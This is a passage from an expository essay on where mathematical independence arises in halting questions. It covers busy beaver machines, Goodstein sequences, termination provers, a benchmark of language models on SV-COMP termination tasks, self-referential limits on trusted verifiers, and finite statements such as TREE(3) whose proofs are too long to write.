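At the other end, ZF settles whether each machine with up to five states halts. There are 21^10, or about 17 trillion, five-state tables. In 2024 the bbchallenge collaboration completed a proof in the proof assistant Rocq that BB(5) = 47,176,870, which required showing that every five-state machine still running after that many steps runs forever. According to BusyBeaverWiki's July 2026 bulletin, contributors that month finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, a project Marcelo Fornet had begun with Claude. Rocq can prove some things that ZF cannot, but this proof uses only methods available in ZF. The smallest number of states at which ZF fails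 to determine BB(n) is therefore from 6 to 215.

Six-state machines can run far longer before halting. One halts only after more steps than a tower of ten million tens (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on). BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that on 30 October 2026 contributors had yet to decide 1,303 six-state machines, or 608 if machines known to have the same halting outcome count as one. The second figure was 1,326 at the end of 2025, according to the wiki's page on undecided machines. AI systems did a substantial part of the recent work.

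The best-known of the undecided machines is Antihydra. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces the machine's behavior to a simple rule. A number h starts at 8 and a counter starts at 0. At each step, the counter goes up by 2 if h is even and down by 1 if h is odd, and then h increases by half its value, rounded down. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1. The first six values of h are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and 60, which take the counter to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and 9. Researchers call such rules Collatz-like, after the problem of whether repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1.

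If odd and even values turned up like heads and tails, the counter would grow by half a unit per round on average. Let P(c) be the chance that it ever reaches −1 from c. One more round takes it to c − 1 or c + 2 with equal probability, so

P(c) = ½P(c − 1) + ½P(c + 2).

The solution that equals 1 at −1 and approaches 0 as c grows is P(c) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(c + 1), or about 0.618^(c + 1). Simulations have followed the rule for 2^38 rounds, by which point the counter was above 2^37. From there, the chance of ever halting is less than 1 in 10^(28 billion). This estimate is weak because it relies on the coin-flip assumption. A proof would need to control the odd and even values of a sequence that grows like the powers of 3/2, and such sequences are notoriously difficult to analyse.

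Contributors give more even odds for another undecided six-state machine, with about a 2 in 5 chance that it halts and a 3 in 5 chance that it settles into a repeating pattern.

### Where independence might begin

In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that ZF fails to determine BB(n) by n = 20, and that PA fails by n = 10. Five years later, after the huge new lower bound on BB(6), he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether to lower the figure for ZFC to 7, 8 or 9. Asked why, he said he had no firm reason, but "it seems like I ought to adjust downwards" from wherever he had thought independence began. A commenter, Joshua Zelinsky, gave a fuller argument, that if a six-state machine can run for so long before halting, very small machines can do very complicated things, and some may be too complicated for ZFC to analyse.

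The argument is indirect, because the machine with the long run halts, and independence can arise only for machines that run forever. There is also some evidence about machines that might run forever. BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR*, a review of research in 2025, describes an undecided machine whose rule divides pairs of numbers into two regions and applies a different linear formula in each. Amir Ben-Amram proved in 2015 that rules of this kind can carry out any computation if they act on pairs and have enough regions, or if they have only two regions but act on longer lists of numbers. But this does not show that a rule limited to pairs and two regions can do so, let alone that ZFC cannot settle whether this machine halts.

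A machine can resist analysis without being independent. Researchers reduced the list of undecided six-state machines by more than half in the first ten months of 2026 without needing any axiom beyond ZFC. Machines with far fewer than 215 states can also encode ordinary mathematical problems. Aaronson describes a 27-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A machine of this size may be extremely hard to settle simply because it encodes a hard problem. The conjecture of 20 states for ZF could well be right, but nobody has yet found such a machine.

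### How common independence is

The shortest example does not show how common independence is among typical programs or sentences. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* (Michel, 2004) connects with busy beavers, describes a family of statements that are almost all independent. The complexity of a number is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For each sound theory such as ZFC, there is a limit L such that the theory never proves that any particular number has complexity above L. Only finitely many numbers have complexity L or less, so the statement "the complexity of k is above L" is true but unprovable for all but finitely many k.

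The argument uses a program that searches for a proof that some number has complexity above L and prints the first such number it finds. The program contains little more than the axioms and the digits of L, so it is shorter than L when L is large enough. If it found a proof, the number it printed would have complexity below L, and the theory would have proved a falsehood.

Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen (2005), in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, conclude much more broadly that, for a theory like PA or ZFC, the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows. This cannot be correct if the probability means the proportion of true sentences in ordinary notation that are provable. Putting "0 = 0 or" in front of any sentence gives a theorem only a few symbols longer. For such theorems to make up a vanishing share of the sentences of length n,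 the number of sentences would have to grow faster than any exponential function of n, but an alphabet of q symbols allows only q^n strings of length n. The share of theorems among all strings of symbols does vanish, but most of those strings are not sentences.

The share of unprovable truths does not tend to zero either, because we can join a true independent sentence to one of these padded theorems with "and". So both provable and unprovable sentences are common among long random ones, but largely because of this padding.

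Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2006) that an algorithm can correctly decide halting for nearly all Turing machines of a certain type. These machines have a tape with a left end, and a machine that runs off that end counts as not halting. A random machine with many states usually enters many new states before it repeats one. Each new state's table entry is random, so the machine moves left or right as if by coin flips, and such a walk eventually steps off the end. The algorithm runs the machine until it halts, runs off the tape or repeats a state, and answers in the first two cases. The share of n-state machines it answers for tends to 100% as n grows.

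This result does not conflict with either of the others, because the undecidable cases can all lie among the remaining machines, whose share shrinks toward zero. It also depends on machines running off the end of their tape, which the usual busy beaver machines cannot do because their tape has no end. Many of those machines are still trivial. Each entry in a machine's table has a 1 in 4n + 1 chance of being "halt", so for large n about 61% of tables contain no "halt", and those machines run forever.

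The way programs are written matters too. A large table can contain a copy of the 215-state machine, but each copied entry must specify one particular next state, and a random entry is less likely to do so as the number of states grows. The share of tables that contain a copy in their first 215 states therefore shrinks to zero. In a programming language that ignores any text after the end of the program, a fixed share of long random texts would begin with the contradiction search. If the search took 4,200 bits in that language, the share would be 2^(−4,200), so small that an agent drawing programs at random would in practice never meet one this way. People and AI systems do not write programs at random, so none of these proportions is a good estimate for the programs an agent will have to judge.

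### Predicting these machines over a finite run

An agent with a horizon of T steps can easily predict whether the contradiction search M will halt within that horizon, for any T a real agent could care about. Suppose M uses ten symbols and tries strings in order of length. Even if it checked 10^18 strings a second for ten billion years, it would not finish the strings of 36 symbols. M could find a contradiction in ZF in that time only if the proof had at most 36 symbols. An agent can therefore be almost certain that M will not halt within T steps, even if it has some doubt that ZF is consistent.

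The same holds for the six-state machines. Researchers followed Antihydra's rule for 2^38 rounds without running the machine step by step. Since h grows by about half in each round, and the machine needs at least about h steps to process it, those rounds correspond to more than 10^(48 billion) steps of the original machine. This settles what Antihydra does within any feasible horizon, although no one has proved whether it ever halts. The record-holding six-state machine does halt, but so late that an agent with a feasible horizon can treat it as if it never halts.

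The prediction about M relies on M's search being inefficient. A program that looked for contradictions with a modern theorem prover would reach much longer proofs within the same T. To predict that this program will not halt within T, the agent has to be confident that a good prover could not find a contradiction in ZF in that time. Mathematicians have used ZF for a long time and in many ways without finding one, which is strong evidence for this.

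## Proving that software terminates

Engineers usually want a program to halt on every input, not just on one. "This program halts on every input" is a Π2 statement, so even a proof that it is independent would not show whether it is true. Programs that search for a contradiction in ZFC are artificial examples of independence, because people designed them for that purpose. But some simple programs also halt on every input although PA cannot prove it. The best-known one only rewrites a number and subtracts 1.

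### Goodstein sequences

To build a Goodstein sequence, we write a starting number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, and their exponents too, until nothing larger than 2 appears. For example, 266 is 2^8 + 2^3 + 2, which becomes 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. To get the next number, we change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in the same way with powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. A program can compute this sequence and halt if it reaches 0.

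The sequence starts at 4, which is 2^2, and the first step gives 3^3 − 1 = 26. The last column of the table is used in the proof that the sequence ends.

| Base | Number | Written in that base | Base replaced by ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 1 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5^2 + 2·5 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6^2 + 6 + 5 | ω^2·2 + ω + 5 |

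In the Goodstein sequence that starts from 4, the number at base 5 is 2 × 5² + 2 × 5. The next step changes each 5 to a 6 and subtracts 1, which breaks one of the two sixes into 5 units. Each later step raises the base by 1 and removes one unit, so the units run out at base 11. Using up this multiple of the base doubles the base plus one, from 6 to 12, and using up the other doubles it again, to 24. Using up one of the two squares takes 24 more doublings, which bring the base plus one to 24 × 2^24 = 402,653,184. Using up the last square takes another 402,653,184 doublings. The sequence therefore reaches 0 after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with about 121 million digits. *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (Kirby and Paris, 1982) gives the same formula. Caicedo (2007) notes in *Goodstein's function* that the number of steps in the sequence from 5 has more digits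 than the sequence from 4 has steps.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) gives an elementary proof of the independence that arguably uses only methods available in the 1940s or 1950s, so the delay was not for lack of tools.

### Descending ordinals, and why PA stops at ε0

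Goodstein's proof uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinals start with 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω·2, ω^2 and ω^ω. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For instance, any step down from ω lands on a finite number, which leaves only finitely many steps.

Replacing the base with ω turns each number in a Goodstein sequence into an ordinal, as in the table. Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces either base. Subtracting 1 always lowers it. The ordinals therefore decrease as long as the sequence continues, so it must end, and it can end only at 0. The numbers themselves can grow enormously first.

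All these ordinals lie below ε0, the smallest ordinal greater than ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and every taller tower of this kind. PA can code the ordinals below ε0 as numbers. For each tower, PA proves that no sequence it can define descends forever below that tower. But taller towers require induction on more complicated formulas, and any single proof uses only finitely many formulas, so this method cannot cover all the towers at once. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1936 that induction up to ε0, together with elementary reasoning, proves that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA therefore cannot prove induction up to ε0 by any method.

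This shows only that Goodstein's own proof can't be carried out in PA. Caicedo rules out every other PA proof too, by comparing rates of growth. Let f₀(n) = n + 1, and let each later function apply the previous one n times, starting from n. Then f₁(n) = 2n, f₂(n) = n × 2^n, and f₃(n) is larger than a tower of n twos. The list continues through the infinite ordinals, starting with f_ω(n) = f_n(n). The logician Stanley Wainer had proved that if PA can show that a program halts on every input, then some function in this list, at a level below ε0, eventually exceeds the program's output. Caicedo expresses the length of a Goodstein sequence in terms of these functions and finds that it eventually outgrows every function at a level below ε0. For example, the length of the sequence starting from 4 comes from applying f₂ three times to 3, which gives 24, then 402,653,184, then 3 × 2^402,653,211.

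PA can still prove that each individual run halts. The sequence starting from 4 reaches 0, for example, so a list of its steps proves that it does. PA also has much shorter proofs that use induction. Kirby and Paris show that for towers of any fixed height, one PA proof covers every starting number below the tower. PA lacks only a proof that covers all heights together. An agent that needs to know what the program does on one particular input therefore never faces independence here.

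### How termination provers work

Most automatic provers look for a ranking function, which assigns each state of a loop a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. For a loop that subtracts 1 from x until x reaches 0, the ranking function is x itself. Goodstein's proof has the same form but uses ordinals instead of ordinary numbers.

When a loop changes several variables, it can be hard to find a single quantity that falls on every pass. Steila and Yokoyama (2015), in *Reverse mathematical bounds for the Termination Theorem*, give the example of a loop that runs while x and y are both positive. If x is greater than y, the loop simultaneously replaces x with y and y with 2^(x+y). Otherwise it lowers y by 1. Starting from x = 3 and y = 2, it moves to x = 2 and y = 32, lowers y step by step to 1, moves to x = 1 and y = 8, and lowers y to 0, where it stops.

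Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko introduced a method for such loops in 2004. The prover looks for a transition invariant, a short list of conditions such that any earlier and later state in a run satisfy at least one of them. No single condition may allow an infinite descent. In the example, the conditions are "x has fallen" and "y has fallen". Between any two moments, the loop has either replaced x at least once, which lowers it, or only lowered y. Checking only neighbouring states would not be enough, because a loop could alternate between lowering x while raising y and lowering y while raising x. Such a loop lowers one of the variables at every step and can still run forever.

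The proof that this method is correct uses Ramsey's theorem for pairs, a result from combinatorics. If the example ran forever, we could label each pair of moments "x fell" or "y fell". The theorem implies that some infinite set of moments has the same label on every pair. Then x or y would keep falling throughout that set, which a positive whole number cannot do.

Another method, size-change termination, suits functions that call themselves. Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram introduced it. For each call in the program, the prover records which arguments get smaller and which at least do not grow. The standard example is the Ackermann function:

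A(0, y) = y + 1
A(x, 0) = A(x − 1, 1)
A(x, y) = A(x − 1, A(x, y − 1))

Every call either lowers x, or leaves x unchanged and lowers y. An infinite chain of calls would therefore either lower x infinitely often without ever raising it, or lower only y from some point on. Neither is possible. To check this mechanically, the prover combines the records of successive calls until no new records appear. It then checks that, in each record that stays the same when combined with itself, some argument ends up strictly smaller than it started.

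### The axioms these methods need

Reverse mathematics is the study of which axioms a theorem needs. Its five standard systems include RCA₀ and ACA₀. RCA₀ is a weak base theory in which, roughly, only computable sets exist. ACA₀ is stronger and proves exactly the same statements of arithmetic as PA.

Steila and Yokoyama prove that, over RCA₀, the correctness theorem for transition invariants with k conditions is equivalent to a weak form of Ramsey's theorem for pairs with k labels. The weak form guarantees an infinite sequence of moments in which all consecutive pairs, but not necessarily all pairs, have the same label. It is strictly weaker than Ramsey's theorem for pairs, which is weaker than ACA₀.

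Size-change termination rests on two theorems. The first is that the mechanical check succeeds exactly when every infinite chain of calls would make some argument decrease infinitely often. Frittaion, Steila and Yokoyama (2016), in *The strength of the SCT criterion*, prove that this is equivalent over RCA₀ to induction for Σ2 formulas, those of the form "there is an x such that for every y a mechanically checkable condition holds". The second is that every program that passes the check halts on every input. Frittaion, Pelupessy and colleagues (2017), in *The strength of SCT soundness*, prove that this is equivalent over RCA₀ to the claim that no sequence of ordinals below ω^(ω^ω) descends forever. The second theorem can be proved without ACA₀, which its usual proof needs.

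All of these levels lie below ACA₀. So if a prover uses one of these methods and the falling quantities are ordinary whole numbers, PA can also prove that the program halts. Some versions are much weaker than PA. *Proving termination with transition invariants of height omega* (2014) shows that when each condition involves a falling whole number, the programs that the method can prove to halt compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions computable with loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start. The Ackermann function grows too fast to be primitive recursive, but PA easily proves that a program computing it halts.

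A prover need not work within PA, however. *Beyond Peano Arithmetic* (Winkler, Zankl and Middeldorp) expresses Goodstein's process as a set of rules for rewriting formulas and presents software that proves automatically that the rewriting always ends, by searching for a ranking that uses ordinals. *A Mechanizable First-Order Theory of Ordinals* (Schmitt, 2017) adds axioms about ordinals to KeY, a verification system for Java, and uses it to prove that a Java program computing Goodstein sequences halts. Once someone has recognised which ordinals a termination proof needs, independence from PA is not much of an obstacle. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) constructs a harder case, a Goodstein-like process whose termination is independent of ID₂, a theory much stronger than PA.

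### Results on benchmark programs

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested language models on the 2,328 C programs in the 2025 termination category of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. About 66% of these programs halt on every input. For each program, a model could answer that the program always halts or that it can run forever, or the model could say it did not know. If the model answered that the program can run forever, it also had to supply a witness, a graph describing an infinite loop, which a verification tool then checked.

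Under the scoring rules, a correct "always halts" earns 2 points, and a correct "can run forever" earns 1 point if the witness passes the check and nothing otherwise. Wrongly answering that a program can run forever loses 16 points, and wrongly answering that it always halts loses 32. To reduce errors, Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers for each program and counted any disagreement as "don't know".

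| System | Type | Score (maximum 4,079) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | Verification tool | 3,685 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Language model | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer | Verification tool | 3,334 |
| CWM | Language model | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | Language model | 2,895 |
| AProVE | Verification tool | 2,219 |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 546 |

The comparison is inexact because the models and tools used different amounts and kinds of computing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores understate what current models can do.

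GPT-5 was much better at recognising infinite loops than at proving that they were infinite. Only 41% of its correct "can run forever" answers came with a witness that passed the check. Length seems to be a large part of the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid witness 80% of the time on 40 short programs. When allowed to state the exact inputs on which the program runs forever instead, it was right 87% of the time. On another 40 programs, whose conditions involved products and squares, it was right 77% of the time.

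*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) describes a newer system that combines a language model with a verifier. The model proposes a ranking function by filling in four blanks per loop. The verifier checks the proposal and turns any failure into feedback for another attempt. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, the system proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs, 22 more than PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of SV-COMP in 2026.

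### Whether the failures come from independence

The pattern of errors suggests ordinary difficulty rather than independence. GPT-5 failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, but almost never on the groups that test loops, arrays and recursion. The models also did worse on longer code. If independence were the cause, we would expect failures to cluster in programs with intricate loops or recursion, even short ones, because a program of half a kilobyte can behave in ways that ZFC cannot settle.

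Such a benchmark is poor evidence about how common independence is, though. Each SV-COMP task comes with an expected answer, so somebody already had a reason to believe that the program halts or that it doesn't. The collection therefore excludes programs whose behaviour nobody can determine. The results show that independence doesn't explain the failures on these programs, but they cannot show how often it would arise among unselected programs.

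A more general reason to expect little independence in real software is that computers have finite memory. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2^n states. If a program stays within that memory and takes no further input, it either halts within 2^n steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. If it takes input as it runs, it can run forever exactly when some series of inputs brings it back to an earlier state. Either way, a finite check settles the question, and even Robinson arithmetic (Q) can prove the answer. Termination on a fixed machine is therefore never independent of PA or ZFC.

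A program with one megabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000 possible memory states, far too many to examine. Termination provers instead reason about general features of the program, often as if memory and numbers had no limit. That idealised question can be mathematically independent, in which case the agent can't use it as a shortcut to show that the real program terminates.

### A program that consults its own verifier

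Some programs are hard for a verifier because they run the verifier on themselves. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use this in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* to prove that no AI system that is both accurate and trusted can reason at human level about whether programs halt. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

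In the simplest version, the system A always produces an answer and uses no randomness. The program G runs A on the question of whether G halts on every input. If A outputs yes, G loops forever. Otherwise, G halts at once.

If A is accurate, it cannot answer yes, because G would then run forever and the answer would be wrong. So A gives some other answer, and G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore conclude that G halts, but A itself can never give that answer.

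This version of G halts after finitely many steps, so even Q proves that it halts, and the question is not independent of Q or any stronger theory. A could know the proof and still be unable to announce the result, because announcing it would make G run forever.

Panigrahy and Sharan's general proof covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to answer, and it comes closer to real independence. It constructs a program that takes as input another program P and a record of A's reasoning about P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, the new program runs P on the same pair of inputs and changes the output. Otherwise it stops. *Can we know the Whole Truth?* (Panigrahy, 2018) gives the same construction for a program V that checks formal proofs. If V accepted a proof that the new program always halts, we could give the new program its own code and that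 proof as input, and its output would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. When V checks proofs in PA, and PA proves only true claims of this kind, the construction gives another program that always halts although PA cannot prove that it does.

The theorem does not show that people reason better than machines. The human proof assumes that A is accurate, and a second AI system that makes the same assumption can give the same proof. People also have the same limitation as A, since nobody can correctly predict aloud what a program will do if the program listens and does the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. If people trust A only because it has a good record, they can be no more certain of their conclusion about G than that record justifies.

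A version with a time limit matters more for an agent with a finite horizon. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within T steps, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can give a short proof of this. But to avoid being wrong, A must answer "don't know" unless it works on the question for nearly T steps, which is about as long as waiting to see whether the program halts. If A announced earlier that the program would not halt within T steps, the program would halt in the remaining time.

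The difficulty also remains when A answers with probabilities. Suppose that A always finishes its own computation, and that whenever it gives a probability for "halts" or "does not halt", the true chance of that outcome is within 25 percentage points of it. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but on which A must always abstain.

### Whether such programs arise unprompted

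Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their examples are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. They also speculate that programs that call the system judging them may not be implausible once AI systems are general-purpose.

Software often calls a language model, and an automated review process could easily send a model some code that calls the same model. But G also has to query the model about its own behaviour and then do the opposite of what the model predicts. An engineer is unlikely to write that by accident. The closest natural case is probably a launcher that submits its own code to a verifier and, once the code is approved, starts a service meant to run indefinitely. Even there, the engineer would want to know whether the service keeps working, not whether the launcher halts.

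Someone could deliberately write such a program to make a verifier fail. An accurate verifier would only abstain, not give a wrong answer, and its owner could refuse to run the program or give the program to a different verifier. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly reply that any improved system A′ has a troublesome program of its own, but replacing A with A′ does not turn a program designed to contradict A into one that contradicts A′. To judge a particular program, an agent needs only a reliable verifier that the program does not use.

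### How engineers avoid the question

For most software, engineers set a timeout rather than prove that the program halts. SV-COMP, a software verification competition, limits termination provers to 15 minutes of processor time per program. Other systems limit the number of steps instead. On the Ethereum blockchain, each operation uses up part of a budget that the user sets in advance, and the program stops when the budget runs out. Unlike a timeout, a step limit gives the same result on every computer.

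A step limit also changes what remains to be proved. Suppose an engineer stops a program after n^2 + 1,000 steps on inputs of length n. PA proves that the limited program always halts, so the engineer has a guarantee of termination without settling whether the original program ever needs more steps. The claim that it never does is a universal statement, so if it is independent of PA, it is true, and the limit never interrupts a run.

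Some languages accept only programs that halt. The logics of the proof assistants Rocq and Lean require every recursive function to come with evidence that it terminates, such as an argument that shrinks at each call. Without this rule, a programmer could define a number f that equals f + 1 and derive 0 = 1. The Linux kernel similarly rejects small programs that users ask to run inside it if its checker cannot confirm that they will finish.

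These checks reject some programs that would have halted. No language that accepts only programs that always halt can accept all such programs. Suppose the accepted programs that turn one whole number into another are numbered p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The program that takes n, runs pₙ on n and adds 1 to the result also always halts, but its result for n differs from that of pₙ, so it isn't on the list. Programmers in such languages often get around the restriction by giving a function an extra number, called fuel, that falls by 1 at each call, and stopping the function when the fuel reaches 0. For an agent that writes its own software or chooses which successor to build, rejecting a few good programs does little harm as long as an easily verified one does the same job.

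## Finite statements whose proofs are too long to write

An agent with a horizon of T steps can settle any question about those steps by computing them, and listing the steps gives a proof of the answer in Robinson arithmetic (Q). That proof is at least as long as the run. An agent that cannot run all T steps needs a shorter proof, but for some finite questions the shortest proof from a given set of axioms is too long for anyone to write. An agent restricted to those axioms cannot prove the answer to such a question in practice, even though the question is not independent of the axioms.

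### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Gödel showed that some theorems with extremely long proofs in one theory have short proofs in a stronger one. For example, let S be the sentence "PA has no proof of S with fewer than 10^100 symbols". Gödel's coding of proofs as numbers lets S refer to itself. If PA had such a proof, PA could also prove that the proof exists, which would refute S and make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, S is true, and every PA proof of S has at least 10^100 symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. PA does prove S, because there are only finitely many shorter strings and PA can prove that none of them is a proof of S.

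This argument takes a paragraph, and its only substantial assumption is that PA is consistent. So if we add "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom, the new theory has a proof of S of ordinary length.

PA also has a short proof that S is provable in PA. If S is false, it has a proof by definition. If S is true, PA can prove it by checking all the shorter strings. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) cites a 1971 theorem of Rohit Parikh about such statements and calls the statements contrived. An agent that acts only on a PA proof of S itself can never act on S. An agent that accepts whatever PA proves to be provable can act at once, although trusting its own proof system in this way causes other problems.

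Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that if φ is independent of PA, no computable function bounds how much proofs can shorten when φ is added as an axiom. Suppose a computable function did. For any sentence ψ, the extended theory has a short proof of "φ or ψ", since φ is an axiom. We could then use the function to compute how far to search for a PA proof of "φ or ψ", and so decide whether one exists. But PA proves "φ or ψ" exactly when PA plus "not φ" proves ψ, and no algorithm decides what that theory proves.

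In the extreme case, we could adopt S itself as an axiom, and its proof would be one line. Whether a statement's proof is too long to write depends on the theory, just as independence does.

### Kruskal's tree theorem and TREE(3)

The logician Harvey Friedman found finite questions that have the same property but aren't about proofs. They concern labeled rooted trees, which branch out from a single vertex and have a label on each vertex. One tree embeds in another if we can match each of its vertices to a separate vertex of the other tree with the same label, so that the last common ancestor of any two vertices matches the last common ancestor of their partners. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that if the labels come from a finite set, every infinite sequence of finite trees contains a tree that embeds in a later one.

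In the finite version, the first tree may have at most one vertex, the second at most two, and so on, and no tree may embed in a later one. TREE(k) is the length of the longest such sequence with k labels. With one label, the first tree embeds in every other tree, so TREE(1) = 1. With two labels, a longest sequence is a single vertex labelled 1, then two vertices labelled 2, then a single vertex labelled 2. Any further tree would contain a 1 or a 2, so one of the single-vertex trees would embed in it. TREE(2) is therefore 3. Kruskal's theorem implies that TREE(3) is also finite, but it is far too large to write in ordinary notation.

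"TREE(3) exists" is a halting statement. A program can check every sequence of n trees for n = 1, 2, 3, ... and halt at the first n for which every sequence breaks the rule. So even Q proves the statement, but the proof is more than TREE(3) symbols long.

In *273:Sigma01/optimal/size*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Friedman (2006) states that any proof in the theory ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI that TREE(3) exists has at least as many symbols as an exponential tower of 1,000 twos. A tower of five twos already has 19,729 digits. The theory extends ACA₀, which proves the same arithmetic as PA, with induction along infinite orderings that have no infinite descent, but only for properties of limited logical complexity. Removing that limit gives ACA₀ + BI. Friedman estimated the next day, in a reply titled *271:Clarification of Smith Article* (2006), that a proof in this stronger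 theory needs at most "a perfectly normal number like a trillion" symbols. ZFC is much stronger still, and can use an ordinary proof of Kruskal's theorem that takes a few pages.

The lower bound holds because TREE(3) is larger than the running time of any Turing machine that can be proved in ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI, using that many symbols or fewer, to halt on a blank tape. A machine that computes TREE(3) by the search above runs for more than TREE(3) steps, so any proof in this theory that it halts must use more than that many symbols.

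Rick Smith published a version with six labels in 1985, and Friedman's 2006 post *271:Clarification of Smith Article* corrected some slips in its proof. The argument assumes there is a short proof that the longest sequence exists, then builds a sequence that is too long. From the assumed proof, one can extract a long descending sequence of ordinals and draw each ordinal as a tree, so that no tree embeds in a later one. The early trees exceed the size limit, so a preliminary sequence has to come first and continue until the limit is high enough. Each tree in the preliminary sequence has two chains of vertices. Each time the first chain loses a vertex, the second can grow, and the number of ways to label it rises exponentially. About 1,000 such steps give the tower of 1,000 twos.

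For three labels, Friedman only sketched a proof, and he gave no proof of the trillion-symbol estimate. He also announced a smaller example without labels, in which the ith tree may have up to i + 4 vertices. According to *289:Integer Thresholds in FFF* (Friedman 2006), any proof in PA that there is a longest sequence has at least A(10) symbols, where A is a one-argument version of the Ackermann function. This is far more than an exponential tower of 1,000 twos. In ACA, a theory somewhat stronger than PA, there is a proof with at most 10,000 symbols, which would fit on a few pages.

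An agent that reasons in ZFC therefore has no trouble with these statements. Agents with a feasible horizon would not need them, because they can treat a program that halts after TREE(3) steps as one that never halts.

### Finite statements that need large cardinals

Since 1967, Friedman has also looked for simple statements about finite objects that ZFC cannot prove at all. Friedman (2020), in *845*, the 845th of his numbered posts, gives one about lists of integers. Choose positive whole numbers k and r with r > (8k)!, and use only integers from −kr to kr. The statement needs four definitions:

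- A set E of lists of 2k integers is order invariant if membership depends only on which entries of a list are equal and which are larger than which.
- A square is a set of lists of 2k integers that we get by taking some set of lists of k integers and joining each of them to each of them, including itself.
- A square in E is maximal on the multiples of r if no larger square in E contains anything new once we blank out every entry other than 0, r, 2r and so on.
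- The upper shift adds r to each entry that is larger than every entry not among 0, r, 2r and so on. If r were 10, it would turn (10, 13, 20, 30) into (10, 13, 30, 40).

The statement is that every order-invariant E contains a square that is maximal on the multiples of r and unchanged by the upper shift. "Unchanged" means that a list whose shifted version stays in range belongs to the square exactly when the shifted version does.

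For any given k and r this is a finite check, so the whole claim is a universal statement. The check is enormous even for k = 2, where 75 possible order patterns give 2^75 sets E, and r must exceed 16!, or about 21 trillion. Friedman showed that a weak fragment of PA proves the statement equivalent to the consistency of SRP, which extends ZFC with large cardinals well beyond the inaccessible ones. If SRP is consistent, the statement is true and ZFC cannot prove it.

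The post contains no proof of this theorem. In his 2018 book chapter *Concrete Mathematical Incompleteness*, Friedman uses large cardinals to prove related statements but leaves the proof that these cardinals are necessary to a forthcoming book. In *827* (2019), he wrote that about 800 pages of that book, on how sets of numbers relate to their images under functions, were on his website and that the other two parts "remain to be written". Friedman published a full proof, in both directions, for an earlier and more complicated finite statement in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998.

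Mathematicians disagree about whether such statements are natural. *Being Different* (2022), a post on a complexity theory blog, says that most mathematicians do not believe incompleteness affects their everyday work, while Friedman argues that his examples look like the systems they use every day. *Concrete Incompleteness 1* (2010) expresses hope that Friedman's work on sets and functions could bring questions of provability into mainstream mathematics, but also regret that one of his finite statements needs several intermediate definitions.

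Small changes to Friedman's examples can make them easy to settle. *834* (Friedman 2019) compares three versions of a similar statement that differ only in which entries of a list the shift increases. RCA₀, the weak base theory of reverse mathematics, refutes two of them, and only the third is equivalent to the consistency of SRP. A small change to an easy question was therefore enough to reach large cardinals, but Friedman had been looking for such a change for decades. An agent's questions come from its tasks, so the more relevant evidence would be someone reaching one of these statements while working on something else. Friedman expects this to be rare. He has conjectured that every theorem about finite objects in the *Annals of Mathematics* has a proof in a weak fragment of PA.

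### "There is no contradiction shorter than n symbols"

A consistent theory T cannot prove its own consistency, but for any particular n it can prove that no contradiction has a proof of n symbols or fewer, by checking every string up to that length. The number of strings, and so the length of this proof, grows exponentially with n. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, asks how much shorter a proof can be.

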